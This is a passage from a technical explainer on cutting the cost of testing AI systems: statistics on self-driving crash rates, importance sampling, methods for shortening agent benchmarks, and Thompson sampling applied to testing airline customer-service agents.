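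Waymo calculated these figures itself, but an independent study also found a large reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road safety research body, covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

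This comparison took a lot of human work, even though no one had to sit in the cars. Companies report minor bumps that human drivers would never report to the police, so IIHS researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. Of the 736 crashes on public roads, 22% met that standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars. The overall result depends on those 64 crashes and on judgements about which crashes to count.

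*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons with similar results. Over 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower than the human benchmark, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. A study of insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports, also found substantial reductions.

These results don't show how the cars would perform somewhere very different. Waymo's benchmarks leave out freeways, and its cities get little or no snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how the cars handled construction sites. The benchmarks also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car that beats the benchmarks may still drive worse than an alert, sober person.

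American reporting rules mostly provide evidence after self-driving cars are on the road. California has required companies to report the cars' crashes on public roads since 2014, and the national road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required similar reports since 2021. Neither California nor NHTSA requires companies to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. Before a release, Waymo relies on a safety case, which is a formal argument, supported by test results, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It treats the crash record as a later check on that argument. The evidence for a release therefore has to come from tests that produce more information per mile than ordinary driving.

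### Testing dangerous cases more often

Ordinary driving is inefficient as a test because nearly every trial ends safely. If p is the true failure rate and a tester runs n trials drawn at random from normal conditions, the standard error as a share of p is

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

To estimate the failure rate with a relative error of 10%, the tester needs to see about 100 failures. At a failure rate of one in a million, this takes 100 million trials.

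Importance sampling reduces this number by running dangerous situations more often than they occur in normal use, then giving each failure less weight. Suppose that another driver cuts in sharply on one drive in 10,000. The self-driving car crashes on 1% of those drives and never on any other, so its overall crash rate is one in a million. If the tester simulates only drives with a sharp cut-in, about 10,000 drives are enough to measure the 1% crash rate with a relative error of 10%. Dividing the measured rate by 10,000 gives the overall crash rate, with 10,000 times fewer drives than a test of normal driving would need for the same relative error.

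In general, let p(x) be how often situation x occurs in normal use, and q(x) how often the tester chooses it. The estimate is

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if trial i fails and 0 if it does not. A situation that the test includes 1,000 times too often gets a weight of 1/1,000. To see why this recovers the right answer, let f(x) be the chance of failure in situation x. The average contribution of one trial is

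Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × f(x) = Σ p(x)f(x)

Because q(x) cancels, the average is the true failure rate whatever mix of situations the tester chooses, as long as every situation in which the policy can fail has some chance of appearing in the test.

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in nearly every test. Suppose that low sun also appears on one drive in 10,000 and causes a crash 1% of the time, so the true crash rate is two in a million. The tester has not thought of low sun, and the test includes it in only one trial in a million. A test of 10,000 trials then has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a low-sun crash. Almost every such test gives an estimate near one in a million, half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error. In the rare test that includes a low-sun crash, the crash has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 1%. The estimates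 average two in a million, but their variance is about 50 times that of plain sampling with the same number of trials.

### The square-root rule

The tester still has to decide how much more often to run each dangerous situation. If each situation always ends the same way, the best q(x) is proportional to how many failures each situation causes, p(x)f(x). In practice, the same cut-in may cause a crash once and not the next time, because of small differences in timing or random choices by the policy. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows that the best q(x) is then proportional to p(x)√f(x).

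The average of the estimate is the same for every q, so the tester only has to minimise the average square of one trial's contribution. Since c is either 0 or 1, c² equals c, and the average square is

M = Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x))² × f(x) = Σ p(x)²f(x)/q(x)

The values of q(x) add up to 1, so multiplying M by their sum changes nothing. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, then gives

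(Σ p(x)√f(x))² ≤ (Σ p(x)²f(x)/q(x)) × (Σ q(x)) = M

The left side does not depend on q, so no test can bring M below it. M reaches this minimum exactly when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x).

If two road layouts are equally common, and a car crashes on 4% of drives in one and 0.04% in the other, the crash rates differ by a factor of 100, so the rule is to test the dangerous layout ten times as often as the safer one. This takes about 41% fewer trials than testing them equally. Testing the dangerous layout 100 times as often, in proportion to its crash rate, saves no trials compared with equal testing, because crashes in the safer layout become so rare in the test, and have so much weight when they occur, that they cancel out the benefit.

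### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

To use the rule, a tester needs to know f(x), the chance of failure in each situation, but a good policy fails too rarely to measure f(x) directly. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical final version fell once in 110,000 episodes. Testing that version to learn which starting poses were dangerous would have taken far more episodes than training did.

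Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, and the researchers already had records of their falls from training. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting situation and the stage of training. This approach requires the final version to fail in roughly the same situations as the weaker ones. The predictor can still be wrong about the final version's failure rate, because overestimating the risk of every situation by a factor of 50 doesn't change the relative risks or the mix of situations in the test.

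To find a failure, the researchers drew thousands of random starting situations, ran only the one the predictor rated riskiest, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew situations at random, kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and then reweighted the results. Drawing a situation and checking its predicted risk takes almost no time compared with running the agent.

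They tested the method on the humanoid and on a car in a racing simulator. For the car, the situation was the shape of the track, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. The table shows the number of episodes each approach needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The figures for estimating the failure rate are the episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time.

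| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The savings are much smaller for estimates because an estimate has to cover all dangerous situations, while finding a failure takes only one. Finding a humanoid failure took an average of 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor. Including the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor, the speed-up was about 61 times. Later tests of the same agent can reuse the predictor, which spreads the training time over more tests.

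A simpler method is to replay the situations in which the agent failed during training. This often worked better than random testing, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those situations and still failed in others, which replaying old failures would not have revealed.

The researchers also used the predictor to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 versions had never failed, so the researchers could not rank those 36. With the predictor, they chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one they chose with random testing. As with the Gran Turismo checkpoints, the last version was not always the best.

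If the predictor gives a very low risk for a dangerous situation, the test will usually underestimate the failure rate, as in the low-sun example. Uesato and colleagues argue that this is less likely because a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk. For the humanoid, they also used a type of network that predicts higher risk for situations unlike any in its training data. A tester can also run random testing alongside the method and use the random result if random testing finds several failures, which at most doubles the number of tests.

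These protections do not help much if a final agent fails in an entirely new way. For example, a car that learns to drive faster late in training may lose control on bends that slower versions handled easily. The researchers could check their estimates only because simulated episodes are easy to run in large numbers. They measured the true failure rates with 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. No one could run that many tests with real cars and human test drivers, even though that is where needing fewer tests would help most.

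### Traffic trained to be dangerous

The racing simulator had no other cars, but other drivers cause much of the danger on real roads. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding traffic to create dangerous moments for the car under test. The simulated drivers start from recorded human driving, then learn which risky manoeuvres, such as cutting in or braking suddenly, to make and when.

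Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to this because danger is so rare. If only ten moments in a 10,000-moment drive affect whether a crash happens, 99.9% of the training data is irrelevant and obscures the rest. The researchers' "dense" version removes the moments irrelevant to safety and joins the critical ones together, so the network learns only from those. Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing such vehicles, cites another driver running a red light as an example of a moment the method keeps.

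Testers have to record how much more often each dangerous manoeuvre occurs in the test than in real traffic. Suppose human drivers brake hard in 1 of 10,000 similar moments, and the trained traffic does so in 1 of 10. A crash that follows has a weight of 1/1,000. If the traffic makes a second unusual manoeuvre in the same drive, the weight is the product of the two ratios. When a drive includes hundreds of altered moments, this product can become extremely large or small, which makes the estimate unreliable. It is therefore better for the traffic to behave normally most of the time and change its behaviour only when this could affect safety.

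Feng and colleagues report that the method makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster while keeping the estimate unbiased. If the same speed-up applied to RAND's 275 million miles, the test would take between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. At 25 miles per hour, that is 110 to 11,000 hours of driving, which one company could manage before a release. But Feng and colleagues measured the speed-up against ordinary sampling from the same model of traffic. The method lets a tester find that model's crash rate quickly, which is useful only if the rate is close to the real one.

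### Failures outside the simulator

A simulator can only produce failures that its builders have given it the means to represent. If it does not model glare, it cannot show a camera failing in low sun, and reweighting will not correct the estimate. Similarly, if no driver in the recorded data reverses down a slip road, the model may give this manoeuvre a probability of zero, in which case the test will never include it. The death in September 2025 is a harder case because the motorcyclist died when another car hit them after the first collision. A simulator that stopped each trial at the first impact would have recorded a minor crash.

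Feng and colleagues partly answered this objection by testing a real car on highway and urban test tracks. A computer added simulated traffic around the car, a form of augmented reality, so dangerous manoeuvres could happen as often as in the simulator without putting other drivers at risk. The tests include the car's real brakes, tyres and computing delays, all of which a simulator might model badly. They provide weaker evidence about the sensors, because a simulated vehicle does not reflect light or radar as a real one would. They also use the simulator's model of how other people drive, so errors in that model remain.

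Records from public roads can test a simulator's model of traffic. Waymo's results differ widely by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the human benchmark predicts 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, where it predicts 169. If a simulator of the same cities predicted a very different mix, the developer would know that its model of traffic was wrong. For example, people might follow a self-driving car more closely than they follow each other, which recordings of ordinary human traffic would not show.

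This check works much better for minor crashes than for serious ones. Waymo's 271.3 million miles include about 183 crashes with an injury, enough to measure their rate to within about 15% at 95% confidence. They include only about three crashes with a serious injury or death, and a simulator could predict anything from one to eight of these without clearly contradicting the record. A company preparing its first driverless service has no such record.

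## Software agents: what a benchmark run costs and how to shorten it

Software agents fail often enough for a few hundred runs to show their weaknesses, so testing them rarely requires the huge number of trials that self-driving cars need. Most runs also need no person, because a program usually resets the computer and checks the result. The main cost is the language model, whose provider charges for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads or writes. An agent that works for hours can read tens of millions of tokens.

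### What agent benchmarks cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a public project that tests agents under common conditions on tasks such as repairing software and using websites. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives costs for seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks. Running one agent on all seven costs a median of about $800, usually with one attempt per task. The leaderboard has records of 242 runs, each of one agent on one benchmark, which cost about $46,000 in total. Costs vary widely with the model and scaffold. A single software repair task from SWE-bench Verified costs between $0.08 and $32, and the most expensive GAIA run cost $2,829.

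Longer tasks cost much more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks, such as repairing a climate-data program or reproducing a published experiment. On average, a task cost $48.41 and took 94 minutes of model time. GPT-6 Astra raised the average cost a great deal, at $397 per task, while the other 14 models averaged about $23.50. A single attempt at all 77 tasks cost between $285 and $30,581, depending on the model, so five attempts with the most expensive one would cost about $153,000.

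Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on *AutoformBench*, a set of 341 tasks in advanced mathematics that require agents to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. With a limit of $200 per task, the 3,069 runs cost $125,606, and failed runs accounted for 61.8% of that. A failed run cost about $57 on average and a successful one about $28, because an agent can stop once it finds a proof but may otherwise continue until it reaches the spending limit.

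In Li and colleagues' test, between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved one. Some of the spending on unsolved tasks is useful, because testers need to learn which tasks an agent fails, but they have reason to look for cheaper ways to find out.

### Why the third hour costs more than the first

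An agent works in steps. At each step, the model reads the record of the task so far, chooses a command and receives the result, which joins the record. The next step sends the whole record again. If each step adds *a* tokens, the model has read this many after *n* steps:

tokens read = a + 2a + … + na = a × n(n + 1)/2

If each step adds 1,000 new tokens, a run of 100 steps reads about 5 million tokens and a run of 200 steps about 20 million, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the cost. At a steady pace, the first, second and third hours of a three-hour run would account for 11%, 33% and 56% of the spending. Li and colleagues estimate 18%, 31% and 51%. Their split is a little more even, probably in part because some agents finish in the first hour and spend nothing afterwards.

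Successes follow the opposite pattern, with 58% in the first hour and 21% in each of the next two. Spending per solved task is $90 in the first hour and $708 in the third.

These estimates leave out the discount that many providers give for cached tokens, meaning text the model has recently read. Li and colleagues therefore call the ratio between the third hour and the first an upper bound. If resent tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, the 100-step run in the example costs about an eighth as much, but doubling its length still multiplies the cost by 3.7.

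When the record nears the model's limit, Arnal and colleagues' software replaces it with a summary written by the same model, which makes the following steps cheap again. The agent loses details of its earlier work but keeps its files. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 79 tasks before its first summary and another 101 afterwards, so a tester who ended each run at the first summary would have missed more than half of its successes.

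### Running a subset of the tasks

The simplest way to spend less is to run fewer tasks. In Arnal and colleagues' test, all nine models solved the same 129 of the 341 tasks, and none solved another 59. These 188 tasks did not affect the ranking because they added the same number of points to every model's score.

Ndzomga proposes leaving such tasks out by running a new agent only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. The rule is based on item response theory, a family of exam models in which a task is most informative when the test-taker is about equally likely to pass or fail it. A task with a 30% or 70% pass rate gives 84% as much information about ability as one with a 50% pass rate, while a task with a 5% pass rate gives 19% as much. Unlike RPOSST, the rule involves no optimisation and sets no limit on the error in an agent's score.

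A subset of tasks chosen from old results might rank new agents badly. To test this, Ndzomga hid some agents, chose the tasks using the other agents' results, and compared the hidden agents' ranking on the subset with their ranking on the full benchmark. One version hid a single agent at a time. A harder version hid every agent that used a particular scaffold, and another chose tasks using only results submitted before the agent being tested. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated.

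| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks kept | New agent | New scaffold | Later agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 89 | 39 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GAIA (general questions) | 165 | 82 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| SWE-bench Verified (50-task version) | 50 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 28 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CoreBench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 15 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
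| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 93 | 0.94 | no data | 0.95 |

Across the six benchmarks with cost data, the rule saves about $447 of the $723 it costs to test one agent, assuming every task costs the same. Hard tasks usually cost more, so dropping them may save more than their share. In Arnal and colleagues' test, the tasks that at most one model solved made up 37% of the total and 52% of the spending.

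The subset predicted rankings much more reliably than scores. Ndzomga also used it to predict each agent's score on the full benchmark. With the best method of choosing tasks, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores when one agent was hidden, but only 65% when its scaffold was new. For example, a new scaffold that adds ten points to every model's score would make every predicted score wrong without changing the ranking.

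Even when the rank correlation is high, a subset of tasks can put agents with similar scores in the wrong order. In the new-scaffold test, even the best method of choosing tasks misordered about one pair of agents in ten. With 30 agents, that is about 44 of 435 pairs, most of them presumably agents with similar scores. The correlations are also somewhat inflated because the subset's results are part of the full results. On Terminal-Bench, the 39 tasks make up 44% of the full score, so a lucky run on them raises both the subset score and the full score. New runs of the same 39 tasks would probably agree with the old ranking a little less.

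The importance of task choice is less clear. On Terminal-Bench, which had results for 101 agents, 39 randomly picked tasks on average preserved the ranking as well as the 30–70% rule did. On Online Mind2Web, the rule averaged 0.92 and random picks averaged 0.81, with one random pick at 0.54. A more elaborate method, which added whichever task best predicted earlier agents' scores, did very well on Terminal-Bench but scored only 0.61 on Online Mind2Web. Online Mind2Web had 300 tasks and results for only 22 agents, so it is easy to find tasks that fit the earlier scores by coincidence.

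Other evidence favours simple selection. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) uses a balanced set of 40 tasks that takes 17% of the full number of runs and keeps about 97% of model pairs in the right order. Almost any balanced set of that size would have ranked the models nearly as well. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites a study in which random sampling was hard to beat for systems absent from the earlier data.

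The share of tasks needed to preserve the ranking of agents varies by benchmark. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that the smallest subset that consistently kept the ranking was 50 of 295 tasks on OSWorld and 52 of 63 on its successor. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that 15 tasks from each of several benchmarks gave a correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking at an estimated 82% lower cost, but notes that this agreement does not make the full ranking valid.

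The 30–70% rule requires five to ten agents to run the full benchmark first, and about 15 for a stable choice of tasks. It fails if few tasks fall in that range, as on SciCode, where only four of the 65 scientific programming tasks did. The right tasks also change as agents improve, so Ndzomga recommends occasional full runs and a new selection if the rank correlation falls below 0.75.

### Deciding between two agents on part of the tasks

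A developer deciding whether to replace one agent with another doesn't need a full ranking. Huang replayed finished benchmarks using a rule that either settles the comparison or leaves it open.

The tester chooses how large a lead would justify switching to the new agent, then runs both agents on part of the benchmark. Each task scores +1 if only the new agent passes, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. A computer draws many random samples from these scores, with replacement, and averages each sample. The tester accepts the new agent if at most 5% of the averages are at or below the required lead, and rejects it if at most 5% are above that lead. Otherwise, the comparison is unresolved.

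Suppose the new agent alone passes 15 of 100 tasks, the old one alone passes 5, and both get the same result on the other 80. The new agent's measured lead is ten points. Only about 1.5% of the random samples show no lead, so the new agent wins if any lead is enough. About 15% show a lead of five points or less, so the comparison is unresolved if the developer requires a lead of more than five points.

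The rule also requires enough tasks from each group, such as each software project or type of customer request. Huang counts a share of tasks as sufficient if the rate of wrong verdicts is at most 5% in each direction, at most 5% of verdicts come before each group has enough tasks, and at most a quarter of comparisons stay unresolved. The table shows the smallest sufficient share for each of three required leads.

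| Benchmark | Systems compared | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 18 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 4 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 24 | over 95% | 55% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The main obstacle was unresolved comparisons, not wrong verdicts. On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks met the targets for errors and coverage but left 94% of comparisons unresolved. The strict coverage rule causes part of the difficulty. When Huang allowed each software project to fall one task short of its share, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to detect any lead.

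A developer can run the remaining benchmark tasks whenever the short test is inconclusive. On AppWorld, about 21% of comparisons were unresolved after 15% of the tasks, so this plan would use about 33% of the tasks on average. On SWE-bench Verified, starting with a quarter of the tasks would use 95% on average. The developer can estimate the saving beforehand only with per-task results from earlier agents.

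Running the cheapest tasks first is a poor way to shorten a benchmark run. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but never covered all three types of customer service in proportion. When this method had to give a verdict, it rejected the better agent in four of the five comparisons where that agent led by more than five points. With only four agents, this is weak evidence of how often the method fails, but the reason it fails is general: cheap tasks tend to be short, so an agent that is better at long tasks gets no credit for it.

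### Stopping a run when its outcome is predictable

The methods described so far leave the cost of each run unchanged. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shortens the run instead. In one example, an agent fixed a bug with a one-line edit at step 23, then kept testing until step 45. Someone who knew the right answer could have stopped the run after the edit and recorded the same result.

The method uses two statistical models, one to predict success and the other failure, both trained on finished runs by other agents. After every step, each model estimates the probability of its outcome from what the agent has done so far, including how often it has edited files or repeated a command, the text of its actions and the computer's replies, and any error messages. If the benchmark includes a correct solution, the models also use a measure of how closely the agent's work resembles it. When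 either probability reaches a chosen threshold, the tester stops the run and records the prediction as the result. The models are collections of decision trees that take less than a millisecond per step, so they add almost nothing to the cost of a run.

Shi and colleagues used more than 21,000 recorded runs from three benchmarks. They hid each agent in turn, trained the models on the others and applied them to the hidden agent's runs. On Terminal-Bench, they also removed every run that used the hidden agent's language model or, in a separate test, its scaffold. The table shows the results with both predictors in use.

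| Benchmark | Threshold | Runs stopped | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95% | 35% | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar model | 90% | 21% | 25% | 43% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar scaffold | 85% | 17% | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon (using many software tools) | 90% | 28% | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |

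The method saves a larger share of tokens than of steps because the last steps of a run resend the longest record. Lowering the threshold saves more but causes more mistakes. On SWE-bench Verified, lowering it from 95% to 75% would save 63% of steps, with an average error of 4.1 points.

The errors in the table are small partly because Shi and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing the errors. For each benchmark, they picked the lowest threshold that kept the average error within about two points. A developer with a new agent has to choose a threshold beforehand. The reported accuracy of 89% to 97% also relies on the failure predictor alone for some benchmarks. Their figures imply that with both predictors and an unfamiliar scaffold, only about 84% of stopped runs got the right result.

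Success was much harder to predict than failure. With an unfamiliar scaffold on Terminal-Bench, 31% of the runs that were stopped as predicted successes would have failed. Shi and colleagues therefore used only the failure predictor when they ranked agents on Terminal-Bench and Toolathlon. Across the three benchmarks, the rank correlations with the rankings from full runs were 0.96 to 0.99.

When only the failure predictor is used, every error lowers an agent's score, because the predictor can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. In the test with unfamiliar models, scores fell by two points on average. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.2 points with the Claude Code scaffold and 4.6 with OpenHands, which changed the measured gap between the two scaffolds by 3.4 points. Agents that often recover from a bad start are likely to lose the most.

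*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports similar savings from a different prediction model. At a 90% threshold, the model saved 20% of steps on one benchmark, where it predicted 84% of the stopped runs correctly, and 16% on another, where it predicted 90% correctly. On a third benchmark, which tests medical agents, its predictions were close to chance. An agent's own claim to have finished is an even worse signal. In Li and colleagues' test, 92% of these claims came in runs that never passed.

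A time limit is simpler than a predictor, but it favours fast models. Stopping every run in Li and colleagues' test after one hour would cut spending by about 82% but miss 42% of the successes. Hunyuan hy4, which takes few steps but is slow at each one, would fall from fourth place to ninth. A spending limit similarly puts expensive models at a disadvantage, which may be what a developer wants if cost will also matter in use. Arnal and colleagues recorded how much each successful proof cost, so someone with a budget of $20 per task can compare a new agent with the published models at the same limit.

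### A 90-task benchmark cut to a third

Suppose a benchmark has 90 tasks, the developer runs each one five times, and each run costs $20. Testing one agent then takes 450 runs and costs $9,000. The developer can afford only $3,000, or 150 runs.

The table compares three ways to use them. As in Miller's example, an average agent's true success rate varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks. The fourth column is the standard error of the score as an estimate of the agent's true success rate on all 90 tasks. The last column is the chance of ranking two agents correctly if their true scores are five points apart.

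| Test | Runs | Cost | Standard error of the score | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 tasks, five times each | 450 | $9,000 | 1.9 points | 97% |
| 30 random tasks, five times each | 150 | $3,000 | 5.4 points | 85% |
| All 90 tasks, 60 of them twice | 150 | $3,000 | 3.5 points | 84% |
| 30 tasks of middling difficulty, five times each | 150 | $3,000 | does not apply | 90% |

The 30 tasks of middling difficulty rank agents best because a small difference in ability affects results on them the most. On these tasks, the five-point gap widens to about seven points. The same effect makes their raw score a misleading estimate of the full-benchmark score. An agent that passes 60% of the full benchmark would pass about 64% of these tasks, and one that passes 40% would pass about 36%. To estimate the full-benchmark score, the developer would do better to keep all 90 tasks and cut the repeats.

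The ranking figures are based on the assumption that the same tasks are hard for both agents. If one agent is better at databases and the other at websites, a set of 30 tasks may happen to favour one of them, so there is more reason to run all 90.

Stopping runs early could reduce the $3,000 cost further. A 25% saving would bring it to $2,250, but the actual saving would probably be smaller on the middling tasks, because their outcomes are harder to predict than those of tasks that nearly every agent fails.

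All the shorter tests are worse at finding rare failures. If an agent deletes the wrong file in one run out of 100, the developer has a 99% chance of seeing this at least once in 450 runs and a 78% chance in 150. The chance is lower still if the fault appears mainly in the tasks left out, or near the end of runs that a predictor stops early. An agent can also spoil work it has done. Li and colleagues found 65 runs, mostly in games and puzzles, whose final score was clearly lower than at an earlier check. Stopping one of those runs early and counting it as a success would have hidden the mistake.

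### Tasks that only the best model can solve

The 30–70% rule also removes tasks that a new model can solve but earlier ones could not. In Arnal and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks and the next best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 211. Astra's total includes 66 tasks that no other model solved, which account for most of its lead. With nine models, the rule would keep only tasks that three to six of them solved, so it would remove all 66. Astra failed only one task that any other model solved, so its score on the shortened test would be close to 100%, and a stronger successor could hardly score higher.

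For this reason, Ndzomga recommends a full run after a large jump in ability, which is also when a full run costs the most. The 66 tasks took 28% of Arnal and colleagues' spending, and the 59 that no model solved took another 24%. A developer who wants to know whether a new model can solve those tasks has to pay to run them, but may be able to save on repeats. When Arnal and colleagues ran two other models three times each on 72 of the problems, each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them. Agents on other benchmarks vary much more from run to run, so a developer should repeat a small sample of tasks before deciding that one attempt is enough.

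## Airline service agents: spending trials on the failures that matter

The shortened benchmarks in the previous section count every failed task equally. A developer testing an airline's customer-service agent has reason to weight failures differently, because cancelling the wrong booking does more harm than quoting the wrong baggage allowance. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury give each test case an impact score, then compare rules for finding as much failure impact as possible with a fixed number of trials.

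Their cases come from the airline part of tau-bench. An agent chats with a customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow the airline's written policy. A language model plays the customer, so no person takes part. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains, the benchmark compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct one. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury set the impact scores before any trial:

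| Impact score | What the case calls for |
|---|---|
| 5 | An action that cannot be undone |
| 4 | A change to the database that involves a payment or needs confirmation |
| 3 | Any other change to the database |
| 1 | Looking up information only |

The researchers used GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They collected 824 trials of 70 cases, 50 from the benchmark and 20 of their own, with 6 to 17 trials per case. Their figures imply that about 350 trials failed, and 24 cases had no failures. They compared the rules by replaying these records. Each time a rule picks a case, it gets one of that case's recorded results, drawn in random order. The rule's score is the total impact of the failures it finds.

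### How Thompson sampling picks the next trial

The best cases to run have a high impact and a high failure rate, but the tester doesn't know the failure rates beforehand. Always running the case that looks worst so far could miss a worse one that passed its first trial by luck. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, avoids this by choosing cases partly at random, with more randomness for cases that have had few trials.

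For each case, the tester keeps a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each failure rate from 0 to 1 is. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. Both start at 1, which makes every rate equally plausible. The mean of the distribution is α/(α + β). Each round has four steps:

1. Draw one random failure rate from each case's distribution.
2. Multiply each draw by the case's impact score.
3. Run the case with the highest product.
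4. Add 1 to that case's α if it fails, or to its β if it passes.

Suppose there are three cases. A cancels a booking (impact 5), B changes a flight for a fee (impact 4), and C looks up a baggage allowance (impact 1). The first trial is a random pick because there is no evidence yet. C is picked and passes, so its distribution becomes Beta(1, 2). The table shows the next three rounds, with invented draws.

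| Round | A | B | C | Case run | Result | New distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 × 5 = 1.50 | 0.62 × 4 = 2.48 | 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 | B | Pass | B: Beta(1, 2) |
| 3 | 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 | 0.20 × 4 = 0.80 | 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 | A | Fail | A: Beta(2, 1) |
| 4 | 0.48 × 5 = 2.40 | 0.66 × 4 = 2.64 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | B | Fail | B: Beta(2, 2) |

Before round 4, A has a higher estimated failure rate and a higher impact than B. B still gets the trial because its draw is high, and the tester finds a failure that a rule that stayed on A would have missed. C can never score above 1, so it could win round 4 only if A's draw were below 0.2 and B's below 0.25. The chance of both is less than 2%.

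### Starting estimates from what a case involves

A test of 50 trials leaves at least 20 of the 70 cases without a single result, and the method above treats all of those as equally likely to have any failure rate. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's second version makes use of features known in advance, such as whether the case involves a payment, a change of cabin or several passengers. After every trial, a logistic regression uses all the results so far to predict each case's failure rate, p̂. The distribution then has

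α = 1 + 2p̂ + failures

β = 1 + 2(1 − p̂) + passes

The prediction therefore counts as much as two trials. If cancellations of trips with several flights have mostly failed so far, the regression might predict an 80% failure rate for an untested one. That case starts at Beta(2.6, 1.4), with a mean of 65%, while a lookup with a predicted rate of 10% starts at a mean of 30%. If the cancellation then passes five of six trials, its mean falls to 36%. It would be 25% without the prediction, which has less effect with each trial.

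### Most of the gain comes from a simple rule

The table shows the failure impact each rule found, as a share of what an oracle could have found with the same number of trials. An oracle is a rule with access to every result in advance. Of the two simple rules, one runs the case with the highest observed failure rate, and the other runs the case with the highest product of that rate and impact. Both pick a random case one time in ten and give untried cases a failure rate of 100%.

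| Rule | 50 trials | 100 | 300 | 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, Thompson sampling with features found 3.5 times as much failure impact as equal allocation. It found about twice as many failures (44 against 22), and their average impact was about 1.7 times as high. Equal allocation used a third of its trials on the 24 cases that never failed, compared with 3% for Thompson sampling with features.

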